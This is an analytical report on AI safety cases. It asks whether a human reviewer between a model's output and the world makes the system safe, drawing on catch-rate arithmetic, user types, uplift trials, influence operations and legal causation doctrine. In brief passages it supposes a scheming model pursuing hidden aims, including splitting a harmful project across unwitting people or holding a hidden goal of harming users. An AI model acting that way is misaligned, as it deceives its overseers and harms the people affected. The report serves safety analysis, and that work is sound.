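# People who act on AI output: safeguard or route to harm in AI safety cases

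## The claim that a person stands between AI output and harm

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have written them for decades, and in the last few years AI developers and government institutes have started to draft them for large AI models. When a model produces text, its safety case often argues that nothing happens in the world until a person reads the text and decides to act on it. This report calls that person a human intermediary, meaning anyone whose action lies between a model's output and its effect. Whether the intermediary makes the system safer is harder to judge than it looks, because the phrase "a human decides" conflates a claim about responsibility with a claim about catching errors.

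### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Operators now had to show that they had met goals set by the regulator, whereas before they had complied with rules it prescribed.

That shift put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. It assumes the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. It also requires a safety case to be about outcomes. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" falls short because it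 describes a process, and on the same reading so does "a person checks every output".

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a patient's record and recommends a drug and a dose. A pharmacist approves, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the ward gives only what the pharmacist has approved. The assistant cannot place an order, open a drug cabinet or message a nurse. The example is plausible, since Habli and colleagues discuss an AI system that supports sepsis treatment in intensive care. One hazard there is that the system needlessly recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

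The top claim in the hospital's safety case might be that the assistant does not increase serious dosing errors. A smaller claim supports it, that harmful recommendations do not reach patients. The evidence could be a log showing that a pharmacist approved every dose the ward gave. The case still lacks an argument, meaning an explanation of why the log supports the claim. A pharmacist who approved every bad recommendation would have produced the same log.

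Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a gap of this kind in a published framework, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

The main protection against that is the defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim in the case, which the case's writers must answer or accept as remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred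 from this that an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph of assertion, with no worked examples or case studies.

They then gave the counterexample of Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, and none of this required stealth. DeepMind could fairly reply that its premise concerned saboteurs and that Knight's failure was an accident. Still, controls that let through an accident of that size give little reason for confidence that they would stop sabotage.

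### Why text output is a special problem

Many controls on AI systems limit which files the model may open, which tools it may call and how much money it may spend. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the harm these limits address from harm caused by content. Harm from content, such as defamation or a leaked secret, depends on the output alone, so a filter can in principle learn to recognise it. Harm from an action depends on the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted, neither of which is in the text. The text of a command to delete a user's account is harmless, but running the command does damage if the user asked only for a demonstration. A permission system can compare the authority used with the authority granted and block the command.

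Harmful advice can pass both content filters and permission checks. A content filter would not flag "Double the evening dose", because the same words are right for one patient and dangerous for another. A permission check has nothing to block, because the assistant only gives advice and the pharmacist is authorised to approve the dose. So even an assistant with no tools or network connection can contribute to a poisoning through an action the hospital authorised.

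This difficulty arose long before hospitals had language models. In 2012, *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, analysed the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI". The passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes it as working like Google Maps, displaying results for the user to "consider, use and export or discard". *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gave the basic objection that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers.

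### Two claims in one step

Safety cases usually argue that AI output is safe because it is only text, which a qualified person has to read and choose to act on. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of AI in policing, calls human review before action the most commonly proposed safety mitigation for AI in high-stakes settings.

The first claim in this step, the chain-breaking claim, is that the person's free choice causes the harm, not the model's output. This is a claim about responsibility, and lawyers have a version of it. They call a later act by another person that contributes to the harm an intervening act, and they call that act superseding when it relieves the first party of liability. The evidence for the chain-breaking claim is about roles and rules, such as who had the authority to approve the dose, what professional standards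 required of that person, and whether the pharmacist knew that the recommendation came from a machine that makes mistakes.

The second claim, independent judgment, is that the person will notice and reject harmful outputs for reasons that do not depend on the model. Evidence about roles and rules has little bearing on this claim. The relevant evidence is how many bad recommendations the pharmacist stops on an ordinary working day, and what information the pharmacist has besides the assistant's own account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as several independent and overlapping layers of protection, so that if one fails the others still work. A pharmacist who reads only the assistant's summary of the patient's record is not an independent layer when that summary is wrong. For example, if the assistant has left out a kidney condition, a dose that is unsafe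 because of that condition will look fine to the pharmacist.

The independent-judgment claim and the chain-breaking claim can each be true while the other is false. Suppose the pharmacist approves a long queue of recommendations at a glance, and one of them kills a patient. A court might well find that the pharmacist failed in a duty to check and is liable. The chain-breaking claim would then have held up in court, though the pharmacist's review did not protect the patient. Or suppose a careful pharmacist stops nearly every bad dose, and a court still holds the developer liable for the one that got through. Then the independent-judgment claim was sound and the chain-breaking claim failed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the question of whether a clinician is responsible for accepting a recommendation without adequate scrutiny. That question is serious,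 but answering it assigns blame for errors that have already reached a patient.

Pharmacists who know they will be blamed for a bad dose may read more carefully, and a defender of the chain-breaking claim could cite this effect. If they do read more carefully, they will stop more errors, and any measurement of stopped errors already includes that benefit. A safety case that adds a separate benefit for liability counts it twice.

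The wording of a safety case's objective can also bring in the chain-breaking claim without anyone arguing for it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective under which risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of "causing" an event with at least 1,000 deaths. On an ordinary reading, that is a limit on deaths. On a legal reading of "causing", a developer could meet the objective by showing that someone else was to blame each time. A reviewer can rule out the legal reading before looking at any evidence, by asking for the objective to cover deaths that would not have happened without the system.

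### The harm formula

What the intermediary contributes to safety is easiest to see in a short calculation:

expected harm = N × s × (1 − c) × h

Here N is the number of outputs over some period, and s is the share of them that are harmful, meaning that acting on them would be a mistake that could have bad consequences. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful outputs that the person stops. The pass-through rate, 1 − c, is the share that still lead to a bad action. The chance that such an action hurts someone is h, which is included because many wrong doses, for example, do no lasting damage. The result is the expected number of harmful events. If some events are much worse than others, the safety case needs a separate calculation for each level of severity.

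If a reviewer's catch rate for harmful outputs falls from 99% to 90%, the share that gets through rises from 1% to 10%, which is ten times the harm. A new model that makes a tenth as many harmful recommendations therefore brings no gain if the reviewer comes to trust it and their catch rate falls by that much.

Each factor also has to be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose half of all harmful outputs contain crude errors, which the reviewer always catches, and half contain subtle errors, which the reviewer misses 40% of the time. If someone acted on the output, a crude error would cause injury 10% of the time and a subtle one 50% of the time. Multiplying the average miss rate of 20% by the average chance of harm of 30% implies that 6% of harmful outputs end in injury. The true figure is 10%, because all the errors that get past the reviewer are subtle and so have a 50% chance of causing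 harm. So h has to be the average for the errors that people miss, since an average over all errors understates the danger whenever the errors that are harder to spot are also more harmful.

The chain-breaking claim changes none of the four factors; it only assigns responsibility for their product. The independent-judgment claim is about c, the pass-through rate, and this is where "a human decides" can mislead. A safety case that includes the claim "a pharmacist approves every dose, so harmful recommendations do not reach patients" sets c at or near zero, usually without stating or measuring it. Because the factors are multiplied together, the case then no longer depends on how many recommendations the assistant makes or how often they are wrong. A reader can test for this by imagining that the model is ten times less accurate. If no sentence of the argument would have to change, the safety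 case assumes a perfect reviewer.

There is reason to expect reviewers to fall well short of perfect, at least for some kinds of output. Relins and Birks contrast a narrow tool that produces a score, which a person can weigh against everything else they know, with a general-purpose model that writes the whole analysis in fluent prose. To find a mistake in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out afresh. Either the model wasn't needed, or the reviewer has redone the work it was meant to save. They conclude that full productivity gains and full oversight are incompatible for such tasks.

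That seems too strong as a general rule. Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. A pharmacist can compare a dose with a reference table in far less time than it takes to plan a treatment. The argument does apply to judgments that no table covers, such as whether this was the right drug for this patient. A single catch rate for "dosing errors" would hide the difference between these two kinds of check.

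The remedy is to test the reviewer like any other safeguard. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human oversight as a control that needs validation, including direct evaluation of its timing, effectiveness and failure modes. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants safety cases to include the results of determined attempts to break a safeguard and evidence about the setting in which people use the system. For the hospital, that would mean sending the pharmacist some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the pharmacist approves.

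Under the rule that a system is unsafe unless shown otherwise, a safety case has to assume a pass-through rate of one until someone measures it, as if the pharmacist stopped no errors. Pharmacists obviously do stop some, but the rule limits credit, the reduction in risk that a safety case can claim for a safeguard, without estimating the true rate. The hospital can claim only as much credit for its pharmacist as its evidence supports, and a log of approvals supports very little.

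## Identifying who acts on the output and what they want

A hospital that wants to count its pharmacist as a safeguard should start by listing everyone who acts between the assistant's recommendation and the patient. A doctor may have asked for the recommendation, a nurse gives the dose, and the patient might ask why today's tablet is a different colour. The safety case needs to state what each person knows, wants and can refuse. Job titles are a poor guide to this because the same person's role changes with the task. The pharmacist is a reviewer when she approves doses, but she is taking advice when she asks the assistant about a drug she has never dispensed, and she is a lay user when she asks a chatbot about her lease at home.

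Most intermediaries fit one of six descriptions:

| Person | Knows | Wants | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed reviewer | The field, and whatever the employer provides about the case | To catch errors, and to clear the queue | Yes, if the job gives them the authority and the time |
| Professional taking advice | The field, but perhaps not the point they are asking about | A sound answer to act on | Yes |
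| Lay user | Their own circumstances, and little about the field | A good outcome for themselves | Yes, but with little to base a refusal on |
| User in crisis | Their own circumstances, perhaps in a distorted way | Relief, or confirmation of a belief | In principle, though the crisis may impair their judgment |
| User who seeks harm | Anything from nothing to expert knowledge | The harm | Yes, but they have no reason to |
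| Person who does not know the purpose | Their own task | To do the job | Yes, but they see nothing to refuse |

### Reviewers and professionals

A safety case that relies on an employed reviewer can make both claims. It needs proof of the reviewer's authority, a measured catch rate, and some evidence about incentives. If approving a dose takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a call to an annoyed doctor, the pharmacist has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the dose. For evidence about incentives, the hospital could start with a record of past rejections and how often someone senior overruled them.

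News editors are employed reviewers too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian and a Russian influence campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News count that found at least 21 of them, under four fake names, in one outlet, the Middle East Monitor.

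The acceptances alone don't show that the editors' review failed, because a catch rate also depends on how many pitches editors turned down. Accepting 100 of 110 pitches would suggest much weaker review than accepting 100 of 5,000. Editors also could not detect the harm from the text alone, since an article can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers because its author does not exist. To catch that, an editor has to check who the author is. Sometimes no editor was involved. For example, one fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where staff do not review posts before publication. A safety case that listed "the outlet's editors" as intermediaries would have treated people who never saw the text as a safeguard.

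Unlike a reviewer, a professional taking advice has not been assigned to check the model. A doctor, an engineer or a government official asks a question and decides what to do with the answer. Here too, professional duties support the chain-breaking claim, and expertise gives some support to the claim of independent judgment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experts can judge a model's incorrect answers critically, whereas novices may lack the knowledge to recognise them. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for the results of a trial that included only novices, so it remains a hypothesis.

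Professionals tend to ask for advice when they are unsure. If a doctor's rate of catching AI errors is measured on questions the doctor could have answered alone, it will overstate the protection on questions the doctor really asks. The test questions should therefore come from a log of real queries, with known errors added to the answers.

### Lay users

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms or their lease usually want the right outcome and are free to ignore the answer, but they often can't tell when it is wrong. For them, the chain-breaking claim depends on whether they understood that the answer might be mistaken, so the evidence has to cover both the wording of the warnings and what users understood from them. The independent-judgment claim can be made only for errors that a layperson can see or can check against another source.

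In one laboratory task in a trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models made their first requests for materials sooner than participants with only the internet, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI access also became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. A plausible reason is that failed experiments exposed some of the bad advice. Someone who asks a model one question about a lease gets no such correction, or gets it months later from the landlord. A developer who wants to count lay users' judgment as a safeguard would have to test it by giving wrong answers to people like the product's real users, in a setting where nobody can get hurt, and recording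 what they do next.

### Users in crisis

Some users are in no state to exercise the judgment that a safety case would rely on, and others have started to let a chatbot make their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Half of the team was at Anthropic.

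A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe for the potential for three problems, which the researchers call forms of "disempowerment": the user might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The model also rated four conditions that the researchers expected to make these problems worse, including the user's vulnerability and whether the user treated the AI as an authority. To protect privacy, the researchers studied patterns through summaries of groups of similar conversations.

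Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two problems were rarer at the severe level, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one conversation in 300. The researchers point out that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

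They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had done something that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message written by the AI and then regretting it. These figures are probably minimums, because the data misses cases where a person acts on bad advice and never comes back.

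The risk varied greatly by subject. The potential for at least one of the three problems was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. So a developer of a health or companionship app cannot rely on the low overall rate in its own safety case.

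The severe rates are less precise than they look. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except the severe ones. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. The order of magnitude is probably right, but a safety case should not rely on the difference between 0.076% and, say, 0.15%.

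The findings about how users responded count against the independent-judgment claim. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief went on believing it. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, so high satisfaction scores are not evidence that users are catching errors. Users in the main sample seldom pushed back when the AI passed moral judgment on people in their lives, but this finding calls for caution because the researchers rated conversations higher partly for deference. Conversations with high ratings would therefore contain little pushback by construction.

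A safety case should therefore assume a catch rate of zero for users in crisis. The claim that the user's choice breaks the causal chain is also weak, because it depends on that choice being free, and the researchers' definition of severe vulnerability includes a severely compromised capacity to decide. Lawsuits against AI companies over self-harm and violence have begun to test this claim. The safety case needs other evidence, such as tests of how the model responds when a simulated user shows signs of crisis. A relative or counsellor might also step in, and would count as a separate intermediary. But Sharma and colleagues found that among users who relied heavily on the AI, a substantial share had no working support from other people, or none that the conversation revealed.

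A group this small can still account for most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 300 harmful answers. Of these, 299 go to users who catch 90% of them and face a 1% chance of injury from each one they act on, which gives about 0.3 expected injuries. The remaining answer goes to a user in crisis, who acts on it and has a 50% chance of injury. That adds 0.5 expected injuries, more than all the other answers combined. The average catch rate across all users is almost 90%, which hides this difference, so the harm formula has to be worked out separately for each kind of user.

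### Users who seek harm

A user who wants to cause harm won't use their judgment to prevent it, and being good at checking the output can make them more dangerous. For example, a poisoner who knows pharmacology will notice and correct a mistake in the assistant's answer. Almost everyone would blame the poisoner, so it is easy to claim that the user's choice breaks the chain from output to harm, but that claim doesn't protect the victim.

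Such a user can still fail for lack of skill or resources. In the harm formula, this barrier lowers h, the chance that acting on the output hurts someone, while the catch rate for useful output stays at zero. A safety case that relies on this barrier needs to measure how much the model raises the success rate of people who lack the skill, which researchers call uplift.

Hong and colleagues measured this in a randomized trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together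 model producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four participants with AI access completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

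This is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%, which is a reason to distrust safety cases that rely on expert opinion about how much a model would help. A cautious writer would use the upper end of the interval and assume the model could make success on such a task 2.6 times as likely.

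In the internet-only group, five of 76 people completed the core tasks without AI, so lack of skill was an imperfect barrier to begin with. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, advantages that an attacker might not have. The trial therefore removed most of the resource barrier and measured skill more or less on its own. But it may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models and could not study between sessions, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face.

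The biggest limit is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns the synthesis of non-novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background, which many of the trial's participants had.

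Treating a model as having a capability is a precaution, and Anthropic does not report that a novice has made a weapon with Opus 5.5. The classification does not contradict the trial, since the models are more than a year apart. But once a developer assumes that the model can make up for a user's missing skill, the safety case can no longer rely much on lack of skill as a barrier and has to depend on safeguards around the model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, which prevent the model from performing certain tasks.

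Users' lack of skill can also stop being a safeguard within months. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. By early October it was treating the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. A safety case that relies on users' lack of skill should therefore not carry over to a new model until someone has repeated the measurement.

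The argument still depends on people lacking expertise at the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic says it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model's failures limit its ability to replace scarce human expertise. In an outside review of the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observes that the decision rests mostly on the models' failure to give testers strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

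A safety case cannot claim credit for a user's lack of skill if the user already has the expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trained scientist may need the model only to save time. For that user, the safety case can still claim credit for obstacles such as controls on materials, or for the developer's record of detecting misuse.

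### People who do not know the purpose

The Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in October 2026 relied partly on people who did not know what they were contributing to. Its operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to research the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region, and they recruited local people to do the research. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their work in good faith. The operators also said that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive Second World War-era nationalist leader. The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, but NPR notes that a Peruvian news outlet did report one such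 school event.

AI played a modest part in this case. Antoniuk reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that much of what the centre published appeared to be the employees' own research. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm model output does through unwitting people, but better evidence that such people are easy to recruit and may see nothing to object to. An employee who checked every assignment carefully would have found ordinary research tasks, because the harm lay in who was asking and why. A model pursuing aims its developers did not intend could divide a harmful project among several people in the same way, so that each request was harmless on its own.

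A developer can't make the chain-breaking claim about an unwitting person, who never chose the harm. The developer might make it about the operator instead, but the operator is a user who seeks harm, and the safety case has to list both people. The developer can make the independent-judgment claim only if the unwitting person can find out what the task is for and has some reason to ask. The evidence would have to show that people in that position check who sent a request. An organisation could measure this by sending its staff harmless requests from a fake authority and counting how many call the real one before they comply.

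The hospital nurse is partly in this position. She knows she is giving a drug to treat a patient, but she may not know that the dose came from a language model. The pharmacist's approval also gives her a reason to look less closely. If the safety case counts her as a second check, the hospital needs to know how often she would question a wrong dose that the pharmacist had approved.

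## Testing whether a person's choice breaks the causal chain in law

Suppose the nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient dies, and the family sues the assistant's developer. The family has to show that the recommendation made a difference to what happened (factual cause). They also have to show that the developer should be held responsible for the death even though a pharmacist and a nurse acted in between (legal cause, or proximate cause). The chain-breaking claim concerns only legal cause, so it can succeed even if everyone agrees that the patient would have lived without the assistant.

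### Factual cause and legal cause

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If the pharmacist would have chosen the same fatal dose unaided, the recommendation fails the test. The test can give the wrong answer when one cause overtakes another. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) discuss a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot before the poison works. She would have died without the shot, so the shot fails the test even though it killed her. A hospital will rarely meet such a case and can mostly rely on the simple test.

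A death usually has several factual causes, and there is no fixed total of responsibility to divide among them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2018) reviews a measure that Halpern developed with Hana Chockler. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

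The fatal dose resembles the 6–5 election. It reaches the patient only if the assistant recommends it, the pharmacist approves it and the nurse gives it. The death depends on each step, so each scores 1. A second pharmacist who also had to approve the dose would score 1 without lowering anyone else's score. On this measure, the pharmacist's signature makes her responsible without reducing the developer's responsibility.

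A high score does not imply blame, because Halpern ties blame to what a person knew or should have known. In his example, a doctor's treatment causes a patient's death, but the doctor, who had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, may not be to blame.

Courts use legal cause to decide which factual causes can create liability. H2O's *Duty I*, a chapter of an online casebook, retells the standard American example, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway employees helped a passenger, who dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which fell on Mrs Palsgraf. The employees' help was a factual cause of her injury, but the railway was not held liable. One explanation is that nobody could have foreseen that helping a passenger would injure someone in this way.

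### When a free choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of how a later choice can relieve an earlier party of responsibility. In *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985), they wrote that courts normally relieve the first person of criminal responsibility if a second person, not acting together with the first, intervenes freely and deliberately, knowing the facts and intending to exploit the situation the first person created.

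The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, but urging someone to do something does not cause them to do it in the same sense, because their decision starts a new causal chain. He conceded that the urging might make the act "very much more likely". The main question in a safety case is how likely the act is, and Williams's principle does not answer it.

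The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in *The Journal of Criminal Law*, gives the facts. A man told Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin, handed it over, and warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The man injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies of it.

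The legal scholar Cherkassky has criticised the courts for applying causation inconsistently in *Kennedy* and two related cases. But the rule held when it was severely tested in the case of Benjamin Field in December 2026.

Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired lecturer, believed that he and Benjamin Field were in a loving relationship, and he changed his will in Field's favour. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, Field spent much of 2015 secretly drugging Farquhar, encouraging him to drink and trying to make him believe he was developing dementia. Farquhar died that October, probably from whisky combined with a sedative he had been prescribed. Field's journal contained what prosecutors said was a plan for the murder.

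A jury convicted Field in 2019 after the trial judge told them that giving Farquhar the drink could count as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him (quoted in *Benjamin Luke Field v R*, Court of Appeal, 2026). The Court of Appeal held that this direction was wrong, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and Field's secret intention did not make his decision any less free, deliberate or informed (Court of Appeal's summary of the judgment, 2026). It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Crown's appeal and confirmed that *Kennedy* remains good law.

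On the prosecution's account in *Field*, Field wanted Farquhar dead, knew his weaknesses and put the means in front of him. That would be an extremely dangerous situation, but the law might still treat Farquhar's decision to drink as the sole cause of his death. Someone who applied that reasoning to a safety case could argue that an AI system with a hidden goal of harming its users was acceptable, provided the users knew what they were acting on.

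*Field* also shows what "informed" means. Farquhar knew what was in the glass, and the man in *Kennedy* knew what was in the syringe. A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose does not know that it is wrong, so by the standard in these cases her choice is probably not informed and would not break the chain. The poisoner who asks the assistant for a lethal dose knows what he is getting, so his choice would break it.

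### The American rules on intervening acts

Most lawsuits against AI developers are American and seek damages, and the rules there are less favourable to the party who acted first. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises those rules in works called Restatements, which judges often follow although they are not binding. Under section 302 of the second Restatement, reproduced in *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), conduct can be negligent because of what another person may foreseeably do, even if the careless party never touches the victim.

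Sections 442 to 449 deal with later acts. Section 442 lists factors a court should weigh before it calls such an act superseding. They include whether the act led to a different kind of harm from the one the first party's carelessness threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and how culpable the second person was. Under section 447, a later person's carelessness does not relieve the first party if they should have realised that someone might act that way. Section 448 is more lenient to the first party when the later act is a deliberate wrong or a crime. A first party who merely created the opportunity for it usually escapes liability, unless they should have realised that someone was likely to take it.

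Under Section 449, the most relevant rule here, a later act does not relieve the first party of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made their conduct careless. In *McEvoy v. American Pool Corp.*, the California Supreme Court quoted an earlier version of the rule that applies whether the later act is "innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious or criminal". For example, a night watchman who leaves his post cannot escape liability by blaming the burglars, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving careless.

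Section 34 of the third Restatement reduces most of this to one standard. When an independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, the first party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In the watchman's case, those harms include burglary but probably not an injury to a burglar's accomplice in a car crash on the way home.

However, the law ordinarily lets people assume that others will obey it, unless they have reason to expect otherwise. In a case about landlords' duties, reproduced in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a court explained that it would be fundamentally unfair to hold private citizens responsible for other people's unanticipated crimes. A developer could fairly rely on this rule if a user did something that nobody had thought of.

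The defence that a user's choice broke the causal chain gets harder to make once the developer has written a safety case. A good safety case lists users who intend harm among its hazards, estimates how many there are and describes the safeguards against them. A plaintiff's lawyer could use it to show that the developer had good reason to expect the crime. A developer that examines misuse thoroughly therefore weakens its own defence. That is a bad reason to examine misuse less thoroughly, but a company's lawyers may well see it as an incentive to do so.

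### The spilled petrol

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example in which legal causation depends on the second person's state of mind. Anne carelessly spills petrol, and Bob sets it alight by throwing a cigarette into it. Lawyers call Anne's spill a cause of the fire if Bob was careless too, but traditionally not if he acted out of malice. The example comes from a real case, *Watson v. Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad* (1910).

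In both versions, the fire would not have happened without both Anne's spill and Bob's cigarette. To explain why the verdicts differ, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. In their legal ranking, not noticing the petrol is the most normal of the three failings, followed by negligently spilling it, then malice.

To test whether Anne's spill is a cause, one imagines the situation without it and checks that the fire doesn't happen. The more normal the imagined situation is, the more readily people call the spill a cause. In the careless version, removing Anne's negligence leaves only a man who fails to notice things, which is fairly normal. Removing Bob's carelessness leaves a negligent petrol spill, which is less normal. The model therefore predicts that people will blame the fire on Anne more than on Bob. In the malicious version, removing Anne's negligence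 leaves a man who wants to start a fire, which is less normal than the spill that remains when Bob's malice is removed, so the model predicts that Bob will seem more of a cause than Anne.

Anne's spill still counts as a cause in the malicious version, but a weaker one. Lawyers turn this difference of degree into a yes-or-no answer because they need one to decide a lawsuit. An engineer who wants fewer fires would clean up the petrol in both versions.

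In longer chains, too, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a cause seems weaker when it needs more abnormal circumstances to produce its effect, and that the number of links matters less. A hospital could therefore put five people between the assistant and the patient without weakening the connection much, if all five usually approve whatever reaches them.

A second person's act protects the original wrongdoer even less when that person does nothing wrong. Under an older American rule set out in H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Liability)*, courts treat people's normal and prudent acts as conditions of the harm, not causes, so the original wrong operates "through the innocuous medium". Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency stops people from avoiding guilt by using an unknowing person as a tool. Both ideas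 would apply to the nurse who trusts an approved prescription and to the researchers in Latin America who did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

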